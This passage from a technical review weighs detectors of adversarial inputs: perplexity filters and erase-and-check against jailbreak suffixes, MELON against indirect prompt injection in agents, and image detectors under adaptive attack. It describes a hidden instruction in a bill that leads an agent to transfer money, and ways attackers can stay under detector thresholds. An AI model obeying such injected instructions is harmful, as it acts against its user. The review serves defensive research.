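These rates are much higher than the 1% limit from Alon and Kamfonas's data, possibly because of how Jain and colleagues chose the threshold. They set it at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without added strings. Those requests are mostly short sentences in plain English, so a harmless but more unusual instruction can easily have a higher perplexity than all of them. PixelDefend avoids this problem by setting its threshold on clean inputs.

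The windowed filter does not always raise more false alarms than the whole-prompt filter, even though it checks more pieces of text. Its threshold is the highest score of any window in AdvBench, so a single odd phrase in one of those requests can make the threshold high. On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, the windowed filter flagged fewer ordinary instructions than the whole-prompt filter.

Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting about one ordinary prompt in ten would be unacceptable. They suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead, such as paraphrasing them before the model answers.

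### Erase-and-check

A third method from 2023 combines leaving out tokens with a guarantee. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a safety filter, which is a model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. An attacker may be able to add tokens to a harmful prompt that make the filter label it safe. Their procedure, erase-and-check, looks for the original prompt underneath:

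1. Run the safety filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then erase the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to a maximum of d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the filter correctly labels a harmful prompt P as harmful, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of it. One of the versions in step 2 has exactly those tokens missing, so it is identical to P and the filter labels it harmful. As with sliding masks on images, this holds whatever the attacker added.

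The procedure therefore detects attacked prompts at least as often as the filter detects the originals. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of the original harmful prompts from AdvBench. A DistilBERT model that they had trained for the task detected 100%, although they tested it on only 120 prompts. The guarantee does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses in their original form, or additions of more than d tokens.

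An attacker might also insert the string in the middle of the prompt or scatter single tokens throughout it. Erase-and-check can cover both cases, but it has to try many more versions. For a prompt of 40 tokens, the numbers are:

| Where the added tokens can be | Most tokens erased | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| In one block at the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered | 3 | 10,701 |
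| Scattered | 6 | 4,598,479 |

On Kumar and colleagues' safe test prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to check for a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six.

### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A safe prompt passes only if the filter labels every version of it safe, so false alarms can build up as they do with sliding masks. If the filter made independent mistakes on 0.1% of versions, it would flag 2% of safe prompts when checking 21 versions and 46% when checking 611. Erasing words can also make errors more likely, because it can change what a sentence means, whereas hiding a small patch of a photograph rarely changes what the photograph shows. For example, removing the last few tokens from "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless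 question about computers, leaves "How do I kill a".

Checking more versions of a prompt did not always cause many more false alarms. When erase-and-check erased blocks only from the end of the prompt, it passed at least 97% of safe prompts with either Llama 2 or DistilBERT as the filter. When it erased blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, the DistilBERT filter still passed 98.3%. One reason is that most versions of a prompt are nearly the same, so the filter's errors tend to occur together. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts labeled "safe". Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts dropped faster as the number of versions grew.

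The 98.3% comes from two errors on 120 prompts, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6%. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which may be tidier than what people type.

Kumar and colleagues also tried faster procedures without the guarantee. One checks the full prompt and a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of attacks with 20 added tokens, even though the sample includes the version missing exactly those 20 tokens only 30% of the time. Erasing part of the added string must therefore often be enough to break the attack.

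### Perplexity and erase-and-check since 2023

The models in these experiments are several generations old, but perplexity filters remain a common check. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ten-token windows to look for signs of attack in a model's responses, with a threshold that flags at most 5% of normal responses.

An operator cannot reuse a perplexity threshold from 2023 without checking it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity values from different language models are not comparable, so a score of 1,000 from GPT-2 has no fixed equivalent on a newer model. A more capable scoring model should predict code and less common languages better, which may reduce false alarms on them. But many prompts now include code, web addresses and output from other programs, so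 operators need to measure the false-positive rate on such prompts again.

The filters also miss attack prompts that do not look strange, as *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) notes. Similar problems arise when a language model looks up documents to answer a question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most malicious documents also flagged a large share of clean ones. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), no manipulated document had a higher perplexity than the highest-perplexity clean document in a collection of about 50,000.

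Erase-and-check's guarantee still holds for newer chatbots, because it depends only on the safety filter. A better filter would also raise the guaranteed detection rate. Longer prompts are a bigger obstacle, because checking for a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 2,000-token prompt takes 39,811 runs of the filter, and each run could raise a false alarm.

### MELON: masking the user's request

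Many language models now work as agents, calling tools to read e-mails, search the web or send money. This exposes them to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that the agent will read. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects these attacks by masking the user's request and running the agent again.

MELON reverses the logic of word-level leave-one-out. Mosca and colleagues' detector treats an input as suspicious when masking a word changes the prediction, whereas MELON treats an agent's behavior as suspicious when masking the user's request does not change it. An agent that is following its user should behave differently without the request, but one that is following hidden instructions may carry on as before.

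Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a bill, and the bill contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. MELON works like this:

1. The agent reads the bill and chooses its next tool call, which is the transfer.
2. Before the call goes through, MELON gives the same model the contents of the bill with a neutral request in place of the user's. This request tells the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
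3. MELON compares the tool calls from the two runs. Both include the transfer, so it stops the agent.

MELON uses a model to turn each tool call into a list of numbers, and raises an alarm if the similarity between two calls exceeds 0.8. It also stores every call from earlier masked runs, because the agent might finish the user's task before it turns to the hidden instructions. The comparison leaves out the agent's written replies, since their wording can differ even when the actions are the same. When Zhu and colleagues included them, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 17%.

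MELON was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task and an attack. The next table shows the average success rate over four kinds of attack and the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack. MELON-Aug also repeats the user's request to the agent to keep it focused on the task.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
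|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | MELON-Aug | 0.3% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini | None | 15.8% | 57.7% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| o3-mini | MELON-Aug | 0.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 28.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 1.3% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON-Aug | 0.7% | 67.0% |

MELON stops nearly all of these attacks, but with GPT-4o the agent completes 12 fewer of the 97 tasks. Nine tasks set off false alarms, a false-positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. The agent follows the same instructions in the masked run, so its tool calls match those in the original run.

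Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms reflect a real security risk, because the agent would be obeying unchecked instructions. That is a reasonable argument for asking the user to confirm the action. But nobody had tampered with the lists, and an assistant that refuses to work through its user's to-do list is less useful. The nine alarms also cannot account for all 12 lost tasks.

Two other detectors in the same test had very different false alarm rates. A small classifier trained to recognise injected instructions flagged 62% of the harmless tasks. GPT-4o, asked to judge whether the retrieved text contained malicious instructions, flagged none of the harmless tasks, but more attacks succeeded with it than with MELON.

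MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although its two runs can happen in parallel. The three models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for agents in late 2026.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof is for a different version, which averages the results of many masked runs with different neutral requests. The bound on its error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs if the runs' errors are independent. That is unlikely, because every run uses the same model and the same text. A user's to-do list could cause a false alarm in most runs at once, and adding more runs would not remove it.

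## Why these detectors raise false alarms on clean data

MELON and other detectors raise false alarms because some clean inputs produce the same signal as an attack. In all nine of MELON's false alarms, the agent was following instructions from text it had retrieved, which is also what happens in an attack.

An operator can choose almost any false-positive rate, because a detector with a high enough threshold flags nothing. The complaint is that the detector misses many attacks once the rate is low enough for practical use.

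### Detection at a false-positive rate of 1%

Some detectors catch most examples of some attacks while raising few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ML-LOO caught 96% of PGD examples on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but only 33% of C&W examples on the DenseNet. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports a detection rate of 98.89% at a false-positive rate of 0.90%, against attackers who did not know about the detector.

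*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) tests its own detector and four older ones at several thresholds. The PASA detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's raw scores and feature attributions change. The next table shows some of the detection rates. The paper sets each threshold on separate clean images, so the false-positive rates on the test images may differ from those in the table's headings.

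| Detector | Data set and attack | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | ImageNet, PGD, 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, PGD, 8 | 13% | 25% | 52% |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, C&W | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| MagNet | MNIST, PGD, 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10, PGD, 32 | 31% | 32% | 100% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, PASA detects 99% of attacked images on ImageNet but 13% on CIFAR-10, with the same attack, the same budget and a ResNet classifier in both cases. MagNet's detection rate on CIFAR-10 rises from 32% to 100% between the last two thresholds, so most of the attacked images must have scored above roughly 90% of clean images but below the top 5%. Whether MagNet catches a third of the attacks or all of them therefore depends on how many of the highest-scoring clean images the threshold flags.

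### Clean images that are hard to classify

Many detector scores partly measure how difficult or complex an input is. The factor p(1 − p) in ML-LOO's simple form is largest when the classifier is unsure, and PixelDefend's likelihood is low for busy photographs. Clean images that are busy or hard to classify can therefore get scores similar to those of attacked ones.

A detector from October 2026 makes this connection explicit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the classifier's margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. Their argument goes like this:

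1. On the original image, the false class is not ahead, so its lead over the other classes is zero or negative.
2. The attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of at most ε. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the classifier's outputs can change per unit of change in the input. The false class's lead can then grow by at most c·L·ε, where c is a fixed number.
3. If the attack succeeds, the false class is now the predicted class, and its margin is at most c·L·ε.

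A detector that flags every image with a margin of c·L·ε or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget ε. If c·L is 4 and ε is 0.5, the threshold is 2, so the detector also flags a clean image with a margin of 1.5. Doubling the budget to 1 would double the threshold to 4.

For ordinary classifiers, nobody can compute a useful value of L that holds for all images, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input, which weakens the guarantee. With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a budget of 0.1, their detector caught every attack they tried and flagged 3.6% of clean images. With a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.5, one version of the detector caught at least 99% of attacks but flagged 93.6% of clean images.

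If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by more than two 8-bit steps, while a budget of 0.1 can change only about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 photograph by one step. The low false-positive rate on ImageNet therefore comes with protection against only very small changes.

In the ImageNet test, Zhang and colleagues also ran an earlier detector, A²D, which measures how much an input must change to cross the decision boundary. Attacked images tend to need only a small change, but so do clean images classified with low confidence. A²D caught 89.5% of the attacks and flagged 11.2% of clean images.

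Clean images can look more suspicious than attacked ones. Bhusal and colleagues found that adding noise changed the classifier's scores less for clean images than for attacked ones on MNIST digits, but more on CIFAR-10 photographs. They explain that a strong attack can push a photograph far past the decision boundary, where noise has little effect, while many clean photographs lie close to the boundary. A detector that treats unstable scores as suspicious would flag those clean photographs first. In their tests, feature squeezing had an AUC of only 0.25 against PGD with a budget of 8 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

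Retraining a detector may not stop false alarms on hard clean inputs. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for adversarial changes to particle-physics data. The same clean events repeatedly looked adversarial, which rules out random variation in training as the cause. Averaging several detectors of the same kind would reduce random errors, but they would still flag these events.

### Masked and filtered copies are unusual inputs

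ML-LOO, sliding masks and feature squeezing all run the classifier on altered copies of the input. Most classifiers have seen few such copies in training, so the prediction may change either because the alteration removed evidence the classifier needed or because it introduced something that confuses the classifier. Researchers who study explanation methods call the second effect missingness bias. For example, a black square on a photograph of a white horse might raise the probability of "zebra" even if it hides nothing important.

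Attributions also depend on the reference value used to replace a feature. Setting a feature to 0 darkens it if the software stores black as 0, but gives it an average value if the software first subtracts the average colour of the training images. Using 0 can therefore produce different attributions for the same photograph. An operator can check how much the choice matters by repeating the test on clean images with other values, such as the average of the neighbouring pixels.

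The effect should be small when a detector masks one pixel value out of thousands, and larger when it alters much of the input. For example, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, applied feature squeezing to measurements from electric car charging stations, where a model looks for faults, theft and other anomalies. One squeezer rounded each measurement to one of 16 levels.

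A filter that badly damages a model's performance will also change its predictions on ordinary data and cause false alarms. In tests by Meskini and colleagues, CatBoost, a decision-tree model, detected anomalies with an F1 score of 0.90 under an attack called DIM, but only 0.27 after rounding. DIM had barely affected the model, so rounding must have caused most of the drop. Rounding was also poor at detecting DIM examples with this model, with an F1 score of 0.15. This may be partly because they used the same fixed threshold for every model instead of setting it on clean data.

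Training the classifier on masked or filtered inputs makes such inputs less unusual to it, as the results for sliding masks showed, but an operator who already has a classifier must then retrain it.

### Several tests at once

Some detectors raise an alarm if any one of several tests fails. ContraNet has three similarity tests, and ViTGuard can use two distances. If four independent tests each flag 5% of clean inputs, together they flag

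1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, each test could flag at most 1.3% of clean inputs, so it would catch fewer attacks. As with sliding masks, the total is lower if the tests tend to flag the same clean inputs.

Feature squeezing avoids this increase by applying a single threshold to the highest score from its squeezers. This keeps the false-positive rate near its target, but the threshold has to be higher, so the detector misses more attacks.

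A detector's false alarm rate depends on how it combines its tests, and Bhusal and colleagues describe PASA's rule in two contradictory ways. In one place, they write that the detector rejects an image if either of its two measurements fails. In another, they write that it accepts an image if either measurement passes, so both must fail before it raises an alarm. If the measurements are independent and each flags 5% of clean images, the first rule flags 9.75% of clean images and the second flags 0.25%.

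Requiring several tests to agree reduces the number of alarms, but the remaining ones may fall on the hardest clean inputs. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for a related problem, poisoned training data, in which someone has tampered with the examples a model learns from. On CC3M, a set of captioned web images with no poisoned examples, the filter removed 5% of all examples but 43% of those that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six measurements.

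### When the clean data change

An operator sets the threshold on one collection of clean inputs, but later inputs may come from a different camera, season or group of users. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve, and a new camera raises all of them by a fraction of a standard deviation. The false-positive rates then change as follows:

| Intended rate | After a shift of half a standard deviation | After a shift of one standard deviation |
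|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The stricter the threshold, the larger the relative increase in false alarms. The larger shift multiplies a 5% false-alarm rate by about five and a 0.1% rate by about eighteen. An operator who has carefully chosen a threshold with very few false alarms may therefore lose most of that benefit when the camera changes.

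The filter in *TraceGuard* ranks examples against the rest of the collection, so an ordinary web image can become an outlier when its neighbours change. The filter removed 5% of CC3M when it processed that set alone. It was then run on a mixture of CC3M and equal numbers of clean examples from the training and validation sets of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. It removed 20% of the whole mixture, but 41% of the CC3M examples and 6% of those from the COCO validation set.

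Simulated data may also differ from real data. The particle-physics detector was trained only on simulated events. *Shapes are not enough* tested it on real collisions from 2012, and about 80% of them passed at strict settings. The paper describes this as good performance, but an operator would still have to deal with alarms on about one real event in five.

Harmless noise can also cause false alarms, as it did for PixelDefend. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) includes alarms on random noise as a standard measurement, because a detector that often flags noise is less useful in practice. Similarly, Meskini and colleagues left out purely statistical tests because industrial sensors drift and their surroundings change.

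### Setting the threshold from a sample

Even if the data never change, an operator can only estimate the false-positive rate. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 clean images, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. On a million clean inputs, that range is 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms. ML-LOO's published results come from tests of about 1,000 images.

A detection rate read from an ROC curve has a related weakness. The false-positive rate on the curve is exact only for the images used to draw it. Bhusal and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the same threshold will give the same rate on test images, so they measure the rate again on those.

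Conformal calibration is a method of setting the threshold that takes the size of the sample into account. The operator computes the detector's score for n clean inputs that played no part in training. The p-value of a new input is then calculated much as in PixelDefend, but from this calibration set instead of the training images:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

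The detector flags the input if p is no larger than the chosen rate α. A new clean input from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. With 1,000 calibration images and α at 1%, the detector flags an input only if its score ranks in the top 10 of 1,001.

This guarantee holds for any score, even a very poor one, but stricter thresholds need more calibration images. With fewer than 99, p can never be as low as 1%, so a detector with a 1% threshold would never raise an alarm. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 images. The guarantee does not apply to PixelDefend's own p-values, because they are calculated by comparing inputs with the images used to train the model.

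The guarantee has several limits:

- It is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. With one particular set of 1,000 images, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.
- It fails if new inputs come from a different source. Recalibrating on recent inputs can fix this, but only if the operator can be sure that they contain no attacks.
- It covers clean inputs as a whole and not each kind separately. If the detector flags 0.5% of plain photographs and 5.5% of busy ones, and one photograph in ten is busy, the overall rate is 1%. A user who photographs forests would see far more alarms than that.
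- It gives no information about the detection rate. A score that ignores the input and returns a random number would satisfy the guarantee.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of input can even out the false alarms, but each kind then needs its own calibration set.

### Clean images that the classifier gets wrong

Many evaluations leave out the clean inputs most likely to raise an alarm. Yang and colleagues used only correctly classified images and compared each attacked image with its original. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the attack, because both groups show the same objects. Bhusal and colleagues also used only correctly classified test images. However, a deployed detector also has to judge blurred, ambiguous and unusual images that the classifier gets wrong.

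Kiani and colleagues tested Argos on misclassified clean images, although they put these outside its scope. The AUC for separating them from other clean images was 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.742 on the ImageNet subset, compared with 0.971 and 0.851 for attacked images. They treat the AUCs for misclassified images as detection rates when they write that Argos detects about 75% to 83% of these images. An AUC does not give the share of images that a detector flags, which depends on the threshold.

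A rough estimate is possible if scores follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 5% of correctly classified images, an AUC of 0.838 corresponds to flagging about 40% of the misclassified ones, and 0.742 to about 23%. The classifier gets 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong and 26% of the ImageNet subset. For 10,000 clean images, this gives:

| Data set | Alarms on correctly classified images | Alarms on misclassified images | Overall false-positive rate |
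|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 475 | 200 | 6.8% |
| ImageNet subset | 370 | 608 | 9.8% |

A test without misclassified images would give a false alarm rate of 5% on both data sets. For the ImageNet subset, that is about half the estimated rate.

Argos misses some natural mistakes because the image resembles the wrong class. For example, the classifier labelled a CIFAR-10 photograph of a tanker truck "airplane". The truck's metal tank looks rather like a wing, so the generative model produced convincing views of an aeroplane, and Argos accepted the label. It did catch an aeroplane labelled "ship". Kiani and colleagues argue that naturally misclassified images are more likely than attacked images to contain features of the wrong class.

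The argument that operators of safety-critical systems would welcome such warnings is good if an alarm means "do not trust this label", because somebody then needs to check the image whether it is adversarial or clean. The argument is weaker if an alarm means "someone is attacking the system" and leads the operator to block a user or start an investigation.

The argument also covers only some of the alarms. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that a ResNet classified 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly on its own, and that accuracy was 88.70% with a detector running at a 5% false-positive rate. If the second figure is the share of images that the system both accepts and labels correctly, then out of every 10,000 images the detector rejected 379 that were correctly classified and 121 that were misclassified. On that reading, it flagged misclassified images at about four times the rate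 of correctly classified ones, but about three-quarters of its false alarms were still on images the classifier had got right.

An operator who mainly wants to catch mistakes should also try a simple confidence threshold, which may do the job just as well.

### When attacks are rare

Most experiments use about as many adversarial examples as clean inputs. In ordinary use, attacks may be far rarer. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. ML-LOO caught 98% of C&W examples on the CIFAR-10 ResNet at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 86% at 1%. With those rates, the operator would see:

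| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 2 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 86 | 14 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

At the stricter threshold, the operator would examine about 117 alarms for every attack found. If each check took 30 seconds, examining all the alarms would take 84 hours, compared with 417 hours at the looser threshold. People who see so many false alarms may start dismissing alarms without looking properly.

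If a detector catches 86 attacks and half of its alarms are to be real, it can raise only 86 false alarms on 999,900 clean inputs. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,600. A test with 1,000 clean images is too small to measure such a rate. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the test would need about 35,000 clean images to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

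| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms at 98% detection, 5% false positives | Real alarms at 86% detection, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The first row resembles a typical experiment, which explains how a detector can look excellent in a paper and still raise more false alarms than its users can handle. The last row may be too pessimistic for a service that attackers target often. An attacker may also send many altered inputs from one account, and a cluster of alarms is much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm.

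Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of the million inputs but would catch no adversarial inputs. In Meskini and colleagues' experiments, one form of rounding had an accuracy of about 0.85, but its detection rate and precision were low.

### What other researchers found

The researchers who propose a detector usually choose its settings, and their results tend to be better than those from other groups. Bhusal and colleagues' comparison includes the simple form of ML-LOO. They computed its attributions with Integrated Gradients instead of masking. These are the detection rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%:

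| Attack and budget | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Simple ML-LOO | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 | 33% | 17% | 5% | 23% |
| BIM, 8 | 3% | 17% | 8% | 11% |
| PGD, 8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| PGD, 64 | 0.1% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| C&W | 45% | 58% | 7% | 98% |

Flagging images at random would catch 5%, so several of these results are no better than chance. Simple ML-LOO caught 7% of C&W attacks, far below the 98% that Yang and colleagues reported for the full detector. The figures are not directly comparable, because the full detector also trains on attacks and uses masking, but the low rate shows that an operator can expect little of the published performance from the simpler version.

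Feature squeezing's 45% against C&W is also far below the 98% or more in its original evaluation. Xu and colleagues tuned C&W for high confidence, while Bhusal and colleagues set its confidence margin to zero, which makes the detector's high threshold harder to reach.

This comparison has its own weaknesses. Bhusal and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, and they chose its noise level by checking which caught the most attacks. Their results also contain errors, including a detection rate printed as 958.2% and some rates that fall when the threshold is loosened, which cannot happen on a fixed set of images.

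The ImageNet results look especially doubtful. For a ResNet, MagNet's AUC is 0.51 against PGD with a budget of 8 but 0.04 against BIM with the same budget, although the two attacks are nearly identical. An AUC of 0.04 means the clean image had the higher reconstruction error in about 96% of pairs of one clean and one attacked image. A difference in how the software prepared the clean and attacked images would explain this better than the attack does.

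Results are no better outside image classification. Meskini and colleagues tested filters, GAN reconstruction and an isolation forest on data from charging stations and environmental sensors. Most of the filters' F1 scores were below 0.5, although rounding reached 0.79 with one model on the sensor data. The GAN scored between 0.28 and 0.36, and the isolation forest between 0.33 and 0.42. A CatBoost detector trained on adversarial examples scored at least 0.93, including on attacks missing from its training set. But the attacks were all closely related, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a different kind.

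### What to do with a flagged input

A false alarm does less harm if the system has a good fallback. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second form of identification for face or voice recognition, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. Asking a user for a password is a minor nuisance, so a 1% false alarm rate may be acceptable for face or voice recognition. A car that made such a stop at one in every hundred clean signs would be hard to use and could cause accidents.

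A second detector can also check the flagged inputs. Suppose the first detector, at a 5% false-positive rate, flags 98 attacks and 49,995 clean inputs. If the second catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the clean inputs, independently of the first detector's mistakes, about 88 attacks and 500 false alarms remain.

The two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because the clean inputs that reach the second detector are the ones that look most like attacks. If the second detector flags 20% of those, 9,999 false alarms remain, the same number as from ML-LOO alone at a 1% threshold. ML-LOO caught 86 attacks at that threshold, so the second detector would add almost nothing. Detectors that use different evidence, such as likelihood and agreement with the predicted label, are more likely to make different mistakes. An operator can measure how much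 the mistakes overlap by running the second detector on clean inputs that the first has flagged.

Another option is to improve the classifier so that fewer clean images lie near its decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples, which tends to increase its margins on clean images. At the same budget of 0.5, their detector's false-positive rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still caught at least 99% of attacks. However, that false-positive rate is still high, and the method requires retraining the classifier.

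## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph all fool the classifier, and the detector flags 990 of them. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector picks one more or less at random, so the detector catches the attack 99% of the time. An attacker who can compute the detector's score picks one of the ten it misses. Real attackers have far more than 1,000 versions to choose from, so a detector that catches 99.9% of the images from an attack that ignores it could still miss every image from an attack designed to evade it.

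A detector can withstand an attacker who knows how it works only if any change that fools the classifier also produces a suspicious score. Testing with a fixed attack cannot show whether this is true, because the attack is not designed to keep the score low. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic. Many of the ten failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

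### ML-LOO's own test

The conference version of ML-LOO adds a test, absent from the preprint, against an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works, including its parameters. Yang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 ResNet by searching for a small change that would make it mislabel the image while keeping the image's score below the detector's threshold, which they set at a 5% false-positive rate. They prioritized passing the detector, then counted how often the attack also fooled the classifier.

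They attacked the simple detector and two versions of the full one. "SD" means that the detector measures dispersion by standard deviation, and "IQR" means that it uses the interquartile range, as ML-LOO normally does.

| Detector | Classifier fooled | Detector fooled | Both fooled | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 100% | 0.31 |
| Simple, SD | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
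| ML-LOO, SD | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO, IQR | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The simple detector gives almost no protection. The full detector does better, and Yang and colleagues emphasise that the attack failed to fool both the classifier and the detector at once on 64% of images.

That 64% includes many images that never fooled the classifier. In the last row, 58% of the images fooled the classifier, 78% fooled the detector and 36% fooled both, so every image fooled at least one of the two. The 64% therefore consists of 42% that passed the detector but kept their correct label and 22% that fooled the classifier but were caught. The detector caught 22 of every 58 images that fooled the classifier, or 38%. Published detection rates normally leave out failed attacks, so this 38% is the figure to compare with the 98% that ML-LOO caught from the fixed C&W attack on the same network, at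 the same false-positive rate.

Even the 38% is probably too favourable to the detector. A gradient-based attack needs a score that changes smoothly with the image. The interquartile range (IQR) does not, so Yang and colleagues had the attack reduce the standard deviation instead. They assumed a constant ratio between the two, which would hold if the attributions followed a bell curve. But extreme attributions affect the standard deviation much more than the IQR, so much of the attack's change may have been to values that barely affect the IQR. When the detector itself used the standard deviation, every image passed. The IQR version may have caught 22% only because the standard deviation was a poor substitute in the attack.

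The detector does force the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average from 0.31 to 1.07. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, that is an increase from 1.4 to about 5 steps per value on the scale from 0 to 255, still below the limit of 8 that many experiments allow. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would be higher and easier for the attacker to stay under, but Yang and colleagues report results only at 5%, on one network and one data set.

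### Argos's own test

The adaptive attack that Kiani and colleagues built against Argos could change each pixel value by up to 8. These are the detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate, with ordinary PGD at the same budget for comparison:

| Detector and attack | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset, 32 × 32 | ImageNet subset, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argos, PGD | 86% | 99% | 64% | 99% |
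| Argos, adaptive | 86% | 71% | 45% | 70% |
| I-Defender, adaptive | 33% | 1% | 1% | – |

Argos performed much better against the adaptive attack than I-Defender and PixelDefend did. But the attack was designed around likelihoods, which are all that those two detectors measure. It targeted only two of Argos's four measurements, the likelihoods of the image and of its internal representation, and did not try to control the two that compare the image with its regenerated views.

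The ablation on CIFAR-10 shows how much this matters. These are the AUCs against the adaptive attack:

| Measurements | Targeted by the attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Representation distance | No | 0.93 |
| Prediction disagreement | No | 0.53 |
| Image likelihood | Yes | 0.70 |
| Representation likelihood | Yes | 0.31 |
| All except representation distance | – | 0.51 |
| All four | – | 0.91 |

Without representation distance, Argos does no better than guessing, so its resistance to the adaptive attack depends almost entirely on this one measurement, which the attack did not target. Even against the measurements it did target, the attack only partly succeeded. It made the representations of attacked images look more normal than those of clean ones, which is why that AUC is below 0.5, but image likelihood still partly separated the two groups. On traffic signs, the adaptive attack did no better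 than PGD, which could mean that Argos is robust there or that the attack was weak.

Kiani and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot control the two view-based measurements without direct access to the views. But the attacker lacks access only to the particular views that Argos will draw. Kiani and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the classifier and the detector, including all the weights, except the random numbers used at test time. Such an attacker could generate views of the same kind and estimate how far they usually are from the image. Randomness makes an attack slower and less precise, but other detectors that rely on it have still failed.

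They also expect optimisation-based attacks such as C&W to do no better than the iterative one they tried, because the objective would be the same. They base this on Argos's success against both types of fixed attack, but their results for larger images give that argument little support. With 64 × 64 images, Argos caught 99% of PGD examples at a budget of 8 but only 37% of C&W examples, so the method of attack can matter a great deal.

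The test doesn't include an attack on all four measurements, which is the obvious one for an informed attacker to try. Nor does it include attackers who choose a false label that resembles the true one. So the figures of 86%, 71% and 45% are best read as upper limits.

### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

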